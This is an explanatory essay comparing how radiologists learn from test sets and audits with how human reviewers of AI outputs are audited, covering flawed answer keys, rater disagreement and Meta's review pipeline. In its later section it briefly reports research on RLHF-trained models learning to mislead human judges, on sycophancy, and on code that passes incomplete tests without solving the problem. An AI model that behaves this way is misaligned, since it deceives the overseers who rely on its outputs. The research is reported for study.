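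The result for positive predictive value is hard to square with the rest of the table. When the share of cancers in a test is fixed, the odds that a recalled woman has cancer depend only on sensitivity and the false-positive rate:

odds after recall = odds in the test set × sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

If we apply the DVD group's odds ratios for sensitivity and specificity to the controls' final scores, the odds of cancer after recall rise by about 2%, not 81%. The unadjusted average positive predictive value also rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 25.3% to 27.5% in the DVD group and from 23.4% to 25.4% among the controls. Geller's team adjusted for which version of the first test each radiologist took, which was sensible because some versions were harder. But that adjustment shouldn't change how the three measures relate to each other, and the paper doesn't explain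 the mismatch.

A rough calculation from the average scores gives a more modest result, with d′ rising by 0.16 in the DVD group, 0.11 in the seminar group and 0.10 among the controls. The DVD may therefore have helped readers a little in telling cancers from healthy breasts, but most of the improvement also happened without it.

The seminar's poor result for specificity is less alarming than it looks, because average specificity in that group barely changed, from 69.3% to 69.2%, while the controls' rose from 64.1% to 67.5%. Radiologists who couldn't travel to the seminar were also randomly reassigned to the other two groups, so those who attended may have been less busy than the rest.

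Geller and colleagues suggest that the controls may have improved because they had received reports on their first test, had got used to the software and, in some cases, had started with a harder version. Without a control group, improvement from these causes would have been attributed to the course. The trial also had fewer radiologists than the 160 planned, so the course may still have a worthwhile benefit.

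### Seventeen studies out of eighteen

Most research on this kind of training looks more favourable than Geller's trial. Geertse reviewed 18 studies of extra training for mammogram readers, including Geller's and Carney's. Seventeen reported an improvement on at least one measure, and in 14 the improvement was statistically significant. Geertse concludes that extra training helps, but rates the studies as mostly of moderate quality. Only four had a control group, and ten had 35 participants or fewer.

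Improving on "at least one measure" is easy. If a course did nothing and researchers tracked three unrelated measures, each as likely to rise as to fall, at least one would rise seven times out of eight, or in about 16 studies out of 18. This can't account for 14 significant results, but a significant gain on one measure may come with a loss on another. Geertse's review includes a study by Urban and colleagues in which 35 radiologists who read few mammograms practised on difficult cases in hour-long sessions. Their sensitivity rose from 76% to 84%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 76%, so d′ rose only from about 1.6 to 1.7.

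People can also do better because they have seen the test before. In four of the seven studies that tested people before and after a course, both tests used the same mammograms. An Italian proficiency test for 537 radiologists required a sensitivity above 80% and a recall rate below 15%. About a third passed the first time, two-thirds had passed after two attempts and 89% after three. Candidates could study a large teaching atlas between attempts, but the test used the same 150 cases each time. Only 146 of the roughly 360 who failed the first time tried again, and they were presumably the more determined ones.

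Using a new test avoids that problem, but the new test may be easier. Fourteen radiologists in Ukraine took a one-day course, and their sensitivity rose from 50.5% to 87.4% while their specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.6%. If all of that was learning, their d′ rose from 0.7 to 2.4 in a day. But each test had only 30 cases, seven of them cancers in the version Geertse describes, so two or three easier cancers could have made a big difference.

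Beginners may have more to gain. A two-day Dutch course on the standard vocabulary for describing mammograms raised new screening radiologists' agreement with an expert panel from 0.41 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experienced radiologists' agreement went from 0.48 to 0.46.

### Coming back every year

BREAST has produced some of the most impressive results. Geertse includes a study of 14 radiologists who took a BREAST test set three years in a row.

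| Year | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers marked in the right place | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 74% | 67% | 51% | 1.1 |
| 2012 | 80% | 74% | 73% | 1.5 |
| 2013 | 89% | 74% | 79% | 1.9 |

These readers found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement. They improved on both the harder and the easier cases, which makes an easier test a less likely explanation. But the study had no comparison group, and 14 people who return three years running are unlikely to be typical. They had also had two years to get used to the format.

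Practice that concentrates on one kind of cancer can help readers find that kind but lower their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly clear. Vietnamese radiologists often missed spiculated masses, which are tumours with radiating spikes. Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, gave 25 of these radiologists a training set in which 19 of the 22 cancers were of this type. The radiologists saw the answers and then read a second, more varied set. They detected 20.6% more of the spiculated masses, but their specificity fell by 18.5%. A standard measure of discrimination fell by 5.4%, while another measure, which includes whether readers marked the right spot, rose by 11%.

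Trieu and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to "context bias", the tendency to see more cancer in a test that contains a lot of it. This doesn't explain the change, because the share of cancers fell from 37% in the first set to 33% in the second. The second set was harder, which may account for some of the loss. The radiologists may also have learned to suspect anything spiky, since the training concentrated on cancers and, as they acknowledge, Trieu's group hadn't chosen the normal cases to teach people what to leave alone.

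PERFORMS, the compulsory British scheme for breast screening readers, issues a set of 60 cases twice a year. In October 2021 it added an optional set to teach readers about features that don't need recall, because false alarms in screening were rising. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, compared 317 readers' results on the ordinary sets before and after the optional one. Readers correctly passed 88.0% of the cases that needed no recall, up from 83.3%, and their overall recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%. These results are encouraging, but the two ordinary sets contained different cases. Chen and colleagues also report no figures for readers who skipped the optional set, and don't say whether those who took it missed more cancers.

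### Do test scores match real screening?

If a test measures the skill readers use at work, readers who do well on it should also do well in the clinic. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues checked this for 83 radiologists who had taken the tests from Geller's project (*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, 2017). They correlated the radiologists' ranks on the test with their ranks in real screening. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same in both, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

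How closely test scores tracked real performance depended on the test. For tests with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 when the researchers scored the test against the experts' recall decisions and 0.37 when they scored it against whether cancer was present. For tests with 30 cancers, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.13 respectively, neither distinguishable from zero. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects real performance better if it has fewer, more difficult cancers. That's plausible, but they calculated many correlations, and the strongest came from only 36 radiologists.

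Earlier studies differed on which test scores correlate with performance at work. Miglioretti and colleagues cite one by Rutter and Taplin in which readers' specificity on a test correlated with their specificity at work, but their sensitivity did not. Another, by Soh and colleagues, found no correlation between specificity on the test and performance at work, but found that readers' scores for marking cancers in the right place did correlate.

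Among 452 English readers, PERFORMS test results correlated only weakly with performance in real screening. The correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recall and 0.26 for positive predictive value. These figures support a weaker claim than that of Chen and colleagues, who say recent work shows that PERFORMS accurately reflects real reading. The scheme does pick out some weak readers, since those it had flagged as outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

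Luck strongly affects both test scores and measured performance in practice, so low correlations between them don't prove that the tests measure the wrong thing. Miglioretti's team estimated each radiologist's real sensitivity from an average of 26 women with cancer. A radiologist whose true sensitivity was 87% could easily be measured at 80% or 94%, and a test with 15 cancers is even less precise. Even if skill carried over perfectly from the test to practice, the correlation would be well below 1.

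At a National Academies workshop, Barbara Monsees, one of the three experts on Geller's panel, suggested that test sets could assess American readers' sensitivity, because these readers see so few real cancers, and that an ordinary audit may be enough for specificity. This is a sensible approach for a department that wants to measure its readers, but with correlations this low, it shouldn't discipline anyone based on one test.

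### Do readers find more cancers at work?

Geller and colleagues measured improvement only on another test, as did most of the studies of practice cases in Geertse's review. One exception came from Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, where mammography specialists did practice exercises three times a year. Sensitivity rose there, and the exercises may have contributed, alongside the changes in staff.

Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers in New South Wales for the two years before and the two years after the year of their first BREAST test. The typical reader's detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 mammograms. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the study had no comparison group.

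The detection rate rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. Those who improved had started lower, with a median of about 53 compared with 62, so some of them had probably just been unlucky in the couple of years before the test. But luck doesn't explain why the change in a reader's detection rate was closely related to how they had answered the test. Readers whose rates rose had a median sensitivity of 92.5% and a median specificity of 66.5% on the test, compared with 85% and 83% for the others.

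The readers who went on to find more cancers were those who recalled freely in the test. Their overall discrimination on the test was almost unrelated to the later change in detection (correlation 0.07). These readers may also have become more willing to recall women in real screening. Recall rates would help to settle this, but Qenam and colleagues analysed only detection.

In more encouraging earlier work by the same team, Qenam and colleagues report that people who took BREAST tests later recalled fewer women and detected more cancers. Among readers who met the Australian minimum of 2,000 mammograms a year, those who took the tests also improved compared with colleagues who had never taken one. This is the best evidence that practice improves clinical reading. However, the readers weren't randomly assigned, and people who sign up for tests may be working on their skills in other ways.

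A better study would be fairly easy to design. A programme that is about to introduce test sets could randomly choose which readers get them first, then compare recall and cancer detection in both groups for several years. Each reader finds so few cancers that the study would need many readers, but a national programme has hundreds.

### When cancers are rare

Test results may not match clinical work, partly because readers know they are being tested. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2012) gives four reasons why the two may differ: the reader is being scrutinised, the setting is artificial, the permitted answers are oversimplified, and abnormal cases are far more common than usual. A false alarm on a test also has no consequences for patients, since no woman will get a frightening letter. British readers recall more than a third of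 the cases in a PERFORMS set, whereas English first readers in real screening want to recall about one woman in twenty.

Most of that gap is reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is ten times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. In a test set where a third of the women have cancer, five out of six women with that shadow have cancer. In English screening, at 9 cancers per 1,000 women, only about one in twelve do. So a reader has good reason to take the same shadow more seriously in the test.

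Readers may become too reluctant to recall patients when cancers are rare. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) studied it by asking volunteers to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the weapons when only one or two bags in a hundred contained one than when half of them did. They had raised their threshold for reporting a weapon but were no worse at telling weapons from other objects.

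In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because in the second session the readers also knew that no patient was waiting for the result.

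Miglioretti and colleagues found no such difference when they compared the test readings with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms. Sensitivity was 73% to 83% in the clinic and 72% to 83% in the tests. But the comparison is weak, because other radiologists had done most of the original readings and the confidence intervals were wide. The tests also included unusually many mammograms that had caused false alarms in the clinic, so the original readings of this selection don't represent normal practice. Evans's team chose their cases in advance and controlled how often cancers appeared, so their experiment is the better test of the effect of rarity, even though it took place at a single hospital.

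Because of the prevalence effect, test scores may overstate how well a reader performs at work. A reader who finds 90% of the cancers in a test set where a third of the women have one may find noticeably fewer in routine screening, where cancer is rare. The effect also limits what practice can do. A reader may learn from a test set what a subtle cancer looks like, then dismiss one at work because the last few hundred women were healthy.

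Wolfe's group tried several ways to make the volunteers more willing to report a weapon when weapons were rare, and most of them failed. The group succeeded by interrupting the search with short bursts in which weapons were common and the volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right. The volunteers then kept a lower threshold for reporting a weapon when weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped.

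A screening service could copy this by giving readers a few minutes of practice cases before each session. The readers would probably also recall more healthy women, because the bursts make readers more willing to recall without making them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The benefit might not last through a morning of mammograms, since the volunteers were not radiologists and their searches were much simpler. BREAST and PERFORMS provide feedback and a high proportion of cancers, but only once or twice a year, far less often than the regular reminders that worked in the laboratory.

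## How can anyone tell that a verdict on an AI output was wrong?

How surely anyone can tell depends on the output. A computer can check a formal proof almost beyond doubt, but the best available check on a chatbot's reply to someone who is thinking about suicide may be another expert's opinion. Radiologists can learn from test sets because biopsies and follow-up mammograms have already settled each case. Anyone who wants to give feedback to reviewers of AI outputs similarly needs reference verdicts to compare with theirs. These references are often late or missing, and even the respected ones contain a surprising number of mistakes.

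### Where a reference verdict can come from

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Source | Example | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof or program test | A computer checks each step of an AI-written proof, or runs tests on an AI-written bug fix | Seconds to hours, once someone has written the formal proof or the tests |
| Later events | A user complains about an answer, or a developer undoes a faulty change | Minutes for a complaint, days to months for a fault, sometimes never |
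| Expert agreement | Several physicians mark the same piece of health advice | Days to weeks |
| Written policy | A moderator compares a conversation with a rulebook | Minutes if the rule is clear, much longer if someone has to rewrite it |

A machine-checked proof comes closest to certainty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow that AI agents solved. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 with a formal proof. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but a person still has to read the formal statement to check that it is the one mathematicians cared about. Program tests are weaker because they cover only the situations their author thought of.

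Users' complaints are the quickest kind of later event. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and asked AI models to revise the faulty answers. The larger of their two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human check on the real conversations. Many complaints also reflect personal preference, as in the paper's example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. By an AI model's count, only 48% of the complaints would apply to other people asking the same question. Users also can't complain about mistakes they don't notice.

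Expert answers take longer. One of the physicists behind *TheoPhysEval* needed about a day to solve a single problem, even when adapting calculations from an earlier paper. A written policy is quicker to consult, but it differs from a biopsy because it records what an organisation has decided to allow rather than a fact about the patient.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Chandra's group collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer supplied by an expert. The best AI agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. At first the researchers thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case the corrected solution matched Astra's. The conventions in two other problems weren't fully specified, so the researchers had to allow for different choices.

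The errors were found because Astra's answers differed from the experts' answers. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

Older physics benchmarks have worse flaws. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six of them. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They found the model at fault on only four. In the rest, the question or its official answer was defective, or the grading program had failed to recognise a correct answer. One program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the official answer was √6P/18, although the two are equal.

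After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of the other benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47% to 79%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Ansari and colleagues had dropped 86 of that benchmark's 202 questions. On it and the three public benchmarks, they also audited only questions that the model had apparently failed every time. That would reveal correct answers marked wrong, but few of the wrong answers marked right. Screening programmes have the same limitation, because doctors biopsy only the women whom readers recall.

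Program tests can also accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from a software project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, then kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

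Those 82 problems are about one in six of the full set, even though the audit left out 362 problems. So three experts per problem were not enough to produce a reliable answer key.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. If an auditor used those tests to grade human reviewers, a reviewer who rightly rejected an incomplete fix would appear to have made a mistake.

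Even a fairly good reference can produce mostly incorrect feedback if every discrepancy is reported to the reviewer as a mistake. Suppose a reviewer gives 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and gets 40 wrong, while the reference is wrong on 50. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about two outputs, and the audit misses those errors because the verdicts agree. The audit finds 86 discrepancies, and the reviewer was right in 48 of them.

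If the reviewers were better, a larger share of the corrections they received would be wrong. If they made only 10 mistakes in 1,000, about five in six discrepancies would come from errors in the reference. Similarly, the physics models had become so good that most of their apparent mistakes were errors in the answer keys. An auditor should therefore look again at a discrepancy, as Chandra's team did, before telling anyone that they were wrong.

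### What a reverted change can't reveal

Later events seem more trustworthy than an answer key, because nobody has to predict them. In software, the obvious example is a revert, which undoes an earlier change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked reverts at a company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

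Over that period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that were reverts also declined slightly, though less review might be expected to let more faulty code through. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a fair but limited conclusion.

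The study provides much less evidence about whether reviewers' verdicts were right. The researchers counted reverts as a share of all changes and did not trace whether each accepted change was later undone, so their count doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. The share can also fall just because there is more code. The researchers estimate that, with heavy use of AI at the end of the study, each developer's reverts had grown 1.4-fold while their total changes had grown 1.8-fold.

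A developer who finds a fault may also write a fix instead of reverting the change. He and colleagues looked for this and found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But they couldn't see which files the fixes touched, so they call the result suggestive. Some reverts have nothing to do with faults, such as those made because a company changed its plans.

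He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone attacks it. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer faults, so a low revert rate could partly reflect less scrutiny. When someone does find a fault, hindsight bias will make the approval look more careless than it was.

### How often physicians and safety raters disagree

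For medical advice and safety, the reference is usually expert judgment, and experts often disagree. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether an AI's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 such cases, nearly all judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

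Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was roughly 0.36, a little below the 0.44 that pairs of radiologists reached when judging cloudy patches on chest X-rays.

Psychiatrists did worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where three of them used shared instructions to score 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and agreed most about attention disorders. In interviews, they described different clinical priorities, such as keeping the patient safe, keeping them engaged or taking account of their culture.

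Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about principles and that better measurement wouldn't remove it. The interviews support this, but some of the gap probably arose because some psychiatrists scored more harshly than others. On some factors, their scores differed consistently by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Like two radiologists with different thresholds for recall, they might have ranked the replies more similarly than they scored them. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how the profession as a whole would divide.

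Clinicians can agree much better than this, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, with an agreement of 0.77. They were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings. Their form had 30 specific items about the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts when needed. They practised together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

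All the raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the scoring system. Their agreement may come from the clearer questions, the training or a shared view within the company. Any of these would make the ratings more consistent without showing that they were right about which chatbots endanger people.

Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed well on how much replies soothed the user (0.80) but much less on a scale called "endorse" (0.40). The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 60 replies.

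Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement either. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people long written definitions of three kinds of harmful content and asked them to label 392 conversations. The share of conversations on which three raters disagreed about whether there was harmful intent was about 2% for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, argue that people can't hold definitions this long in mind. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines.

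### Error, unclear rules or different values

A rater who disagrees with the reference may have made a mistake, may have read an ambiguous rule differently, or may hold different values. It makes sense to tell the rater they were wrong only if they made a mistake.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found examples of all three among 350 AI conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a simple model to each person's past labels to find which features made that person call a conversation unsafe. They then compared these habits with safety experts' labels.

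Some raters had called conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the AI had replied safely. That was an error, because the task was to judge the AI's reply. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly say whether changing the subject was good enough. Oesterling's team think this objection was reasonable.

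A wrong verdict is harder to identify when it depends on values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the AI answered kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The groups seem to have disagreed about whether an AI should challenge a false belief or gently change the subject, and neither had obviously misread the conversation. If an auditor treats the majority's verdict as correct, the smaller group's view will look like a series of mistakes.

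Missing information is another source of disagreement, and probably the easiest to fix. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Perhaps doctors can agree that a reply handles an open question well even if they can't answer the question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that AI models disagree with human labels mainly on texts that also divide people, which suggests that the text or the instructions are often ambiguous.

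But these differences explain only about 3% of the variation in whether HealthBench physicians disagreed. Much of the rest might come from individual physicians being inconsistent, since radiologists often disagree with their own earlier reports. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't test this, because no physician marked the same case twice.

An auditor can tell the causes apart by handing the case back to the rater with the relevant rule. A rater who immediately changes the verdict probably made a slip. If the rater and the auditor use the same sentence of the rule to defend opposite verdicts, someone needs to rewrite that sentence. If they agree on what it means but still disagree about whether the output is harmful, they probably have different values. This won't always work, since a rater whose job depends on the auditor may simply give in.

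Oesterling and colleagues point out that the line between unclear rules and different values is blurry. Someone who rewrites the rule about changing the subject has to decide how much an AI should challenge people, which is a question of values. Once that is decided, a reviewer can be plainly wrong about the policy. An audit against the policy then measures how well reviewers apply it, which is useful to a company, but it can't show that the policy keeps people safe.

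### Where the comparison with radiology fails

Developers train AI models to produce answers that people approve of, so AI outputs can change in response to what reviewers miss, whereas a tumour's appearance doesn't change in response to what radiologists miss. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how it affects people's judgements. Volunteers had a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. They approved more answers after the models were trained this way, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that the volunteers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

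Those models are now old, but researchers have kept working on the same problem. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the simulated consequences of following the AI's advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) deals with a related fault, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In an audit, a second reviewer with habits similar to the first's will probably miss the same mistakes, so their agreement would be even weaker evidence than agreement between two radiologists. Proof checkers and program tests are safer in that a confident tone doesn't affect them. But a model can still learn to produce code that passes an incomplete test without solving the problem.

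AI models also change much faster than cancers do. The developers in He's study saw three major releases from one company between September 2025 and February 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though many of the tasks were flawed. The models' mistakes change too. In *TheoPhysEval*, weaker models applied formulas for a five-dimensional problem unaltered to a four-dimensional one, which an expert might spot at once. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes, in one case taking starting values from a relevant paper when the problem had specified different ones. A reviewer who has learned to catch the first kind of mistake may not notice the second.

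Feedback from the Dutch audits is useful to radiologists even on a three-year cycle, because the appearance of cancers changes little from year to year. A reviewer of AI outputs on the same cycle would learn about mistakes made by models that hardly anyone still used.

Berlin and Swanda say that companies revise their content rules so often that retraining every group of raters each time would cost too much. A verdict that was correct when the reviewer gave it may be wrong under later rules, so an auditor has to judge it by the rules that applied at the time. Radiologists sometimes receive new advice about whom to recall, but the definition of cancer stays the same.

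The most serious gap is that AI outputs have no equivalent of a cancer registry. A registry can reveal a missed cancer that nobody had suspected. But when a chatbot gives dangerous advice that a safety reviewer has passed, the person harmed may not connect the harm with the advice, and the reviewer's employer may never hear about it. The employer mostly hears about cases that somebody noticed and chose to report, and it can't calculate a miss rate from those.

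### Where the comparison holds

Like mammogram readers, reviewers of AI outputs often look for rare problems among many harmless cases. Harmful content was so rare in ordinary traffic that Berlin and Swanda had to add suspicious conversations to their samples, 200 for every 1,000 that looked harmless. There is no obvious reason why safety reviewers would be immune to the prevalence effect.

The volume of work is also growing. At He's company, the load per code reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time, but it doesn't prove that they were tired or careless, because an approval without comment may follow a careful reading.

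*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. In a typical month, humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people whose work gets little review.

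The closest parallel with radiology is that reviewers of AI outputs also get more feedback on their false alarms than on their misses. A reviewer who blocks a harmless output or rejects good code is likely to get a complaint from whoever wanted it. A reviewer who approves something harmful usually hears nothing, just as they would after a correct approval.

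## Do people who judge AI outputs improve when they are audited?

They may, but the evidence is thin. At Meta, audited reviewers became more accurate over four and a half months, but the company was also changing its rules, training and staffing, so it is unclear how much the reviewers learned. There are few randomized experiments, and most gave simple tasks to students or crowd workers. In the clearest one, people improved when they were told immediately whether each answer was right. In some others, feedback helped only when the next cases resembled the previous ones, and the rest couldn't separate learning from the departure of weak workers.

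### How Meta audits its reviewers

Meta runs AI agents that answer customers' messages on behalf of businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company judges those conversations. A reviewer decides whether the agent did what the customer asked. If it didn't, the reviewer also decides whether the agent was at fault or the business had never supplied the necessary information. The reviewer needs a good deal of context, because a promise to deliver in three days can be correct for one shop and false for another.

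Each sampled conversation goes through up to four steps:

1. A human reviewer and an AI judge (a language model that marks conversations) label it independently.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer looks at both labels and the AI judge's reasoning, then decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

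Sending a conversation to a stronger reviewer when the human and the AI judge disagree is close to double reading with arbitration, and it has the same weakness. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so the conversation doesn't go to the stronger reviewer.

Meta also tests its human reviewers by mixing unannounced conversations with known answers into their ordinary work. It uses a separate test every two weeks to help decide who reviews what. A disagreement can lead to a correction for the reviewer, a clearer rule or a change to the AI judge, so it doesn't automatically count against the reviewer.

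### What reviewers' mistakes do to a measured problem rate

Luo and Gao score both the humans and the AI judge by net detection rate, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. They chose it because it links the share of outputs that reviewers flag to the share that really have a problem. Reviewers flag some of the bad outputs and some of the sound ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

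Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = false-positive rate + net detection rate × true rate

Suppose 2% of an AI system's outputs have a problem, and reviewers have 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 outputs, they correctly flag 16 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 sound ones. They therefore flag 6.5% of outputs, and about three quarters of those flags are wrong. A manager who treats 6.5% as the true rate will think the problem is more than three times as common as it is.

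The manager can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the net detection rate: (6.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 = 2%. But a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result considerably. The estimate rises to 3.3% if the manager believes the rate is 4%, and falls to 0.7% if the manager believes it is 6%.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread.

| | True problem rate | False-positive rate | Share of outputs flagged |
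|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 6.5% |
| The AI system improves | 1% | 5% | 5.75% |
| Reviewers raise fewer false alarms | 2% | 4% | 5.5% |

A one-point drop in the false alarm rate lowers the share of outputs flagged more than halving the number of bad outputs does. A company that trains its reviewers well could therefore conclude that its AI system has become safer when only the reviewers have changed. So Luo and Gao advise remeasuring the net detection rate after any change to the product, the guidelines or the AI judge.

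Real reviewers can do much worse than the ones in this example. *EduPanel* (2026) tests whether experts notice errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, a net detection rate of 0.34. If 2% of ratings were wrong in ordinary use, experts like these would flag 10.7% of all ratings, and more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken. They might also catch less than 44% of the errors, because planted errors made up about a quarter of the judgements in the experiment, and people tend to miss more when errors are rare.

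### Did Meta's reviewers learn?

Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' net detection rate rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on each of the four measures that Luo and Gao tracked. The largest gain was in recognising failures that were the agent's own fault. On that measure, the AI judge started near zero, 0.48 behind the humans, then gained 0.55 and finished 0.09 behind. This implies that the humans rose from roughly 0.46 to 0.62. Over the next ten weeks, none of the humans' scores changed by more than 0.05. All these figures come from one agent in one locale.

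Whatever caused the gain, it reduces the number of conversations reviewers need to label. The variance of a corrected problem rate is inversely proportional to the square of the net detection rate, so reviewers with a net detection rate of 0.62 can match the precision of reviewers at 0.46 by labeling a little over half as many conversations.

It is much harder to say that the reviewers learned. The fortnightly tests led to more than 70 reallocations of reviewers, so better reviewers may have been doing more of the work, just as Kaiser's dismissals and reassignments could explain its gains in mammography. Meta was also revising its guidelines, training its raters and changing its audit samples. Luo and Gao say their data cannot separate these effects. The AI judge improved on the same four measures, so the two may share a cause, such as clearer rules, but engineers were also releasing new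 versions of the judge.

Clearer rules can improve performance without any feedback. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared 307 annotators working under different instructions and pay, and found that they performed better with clear rules. If Meta rewrote a confusing guideline, its reviewers could have made fewer mistakes the next day without getting better at judging anything else.

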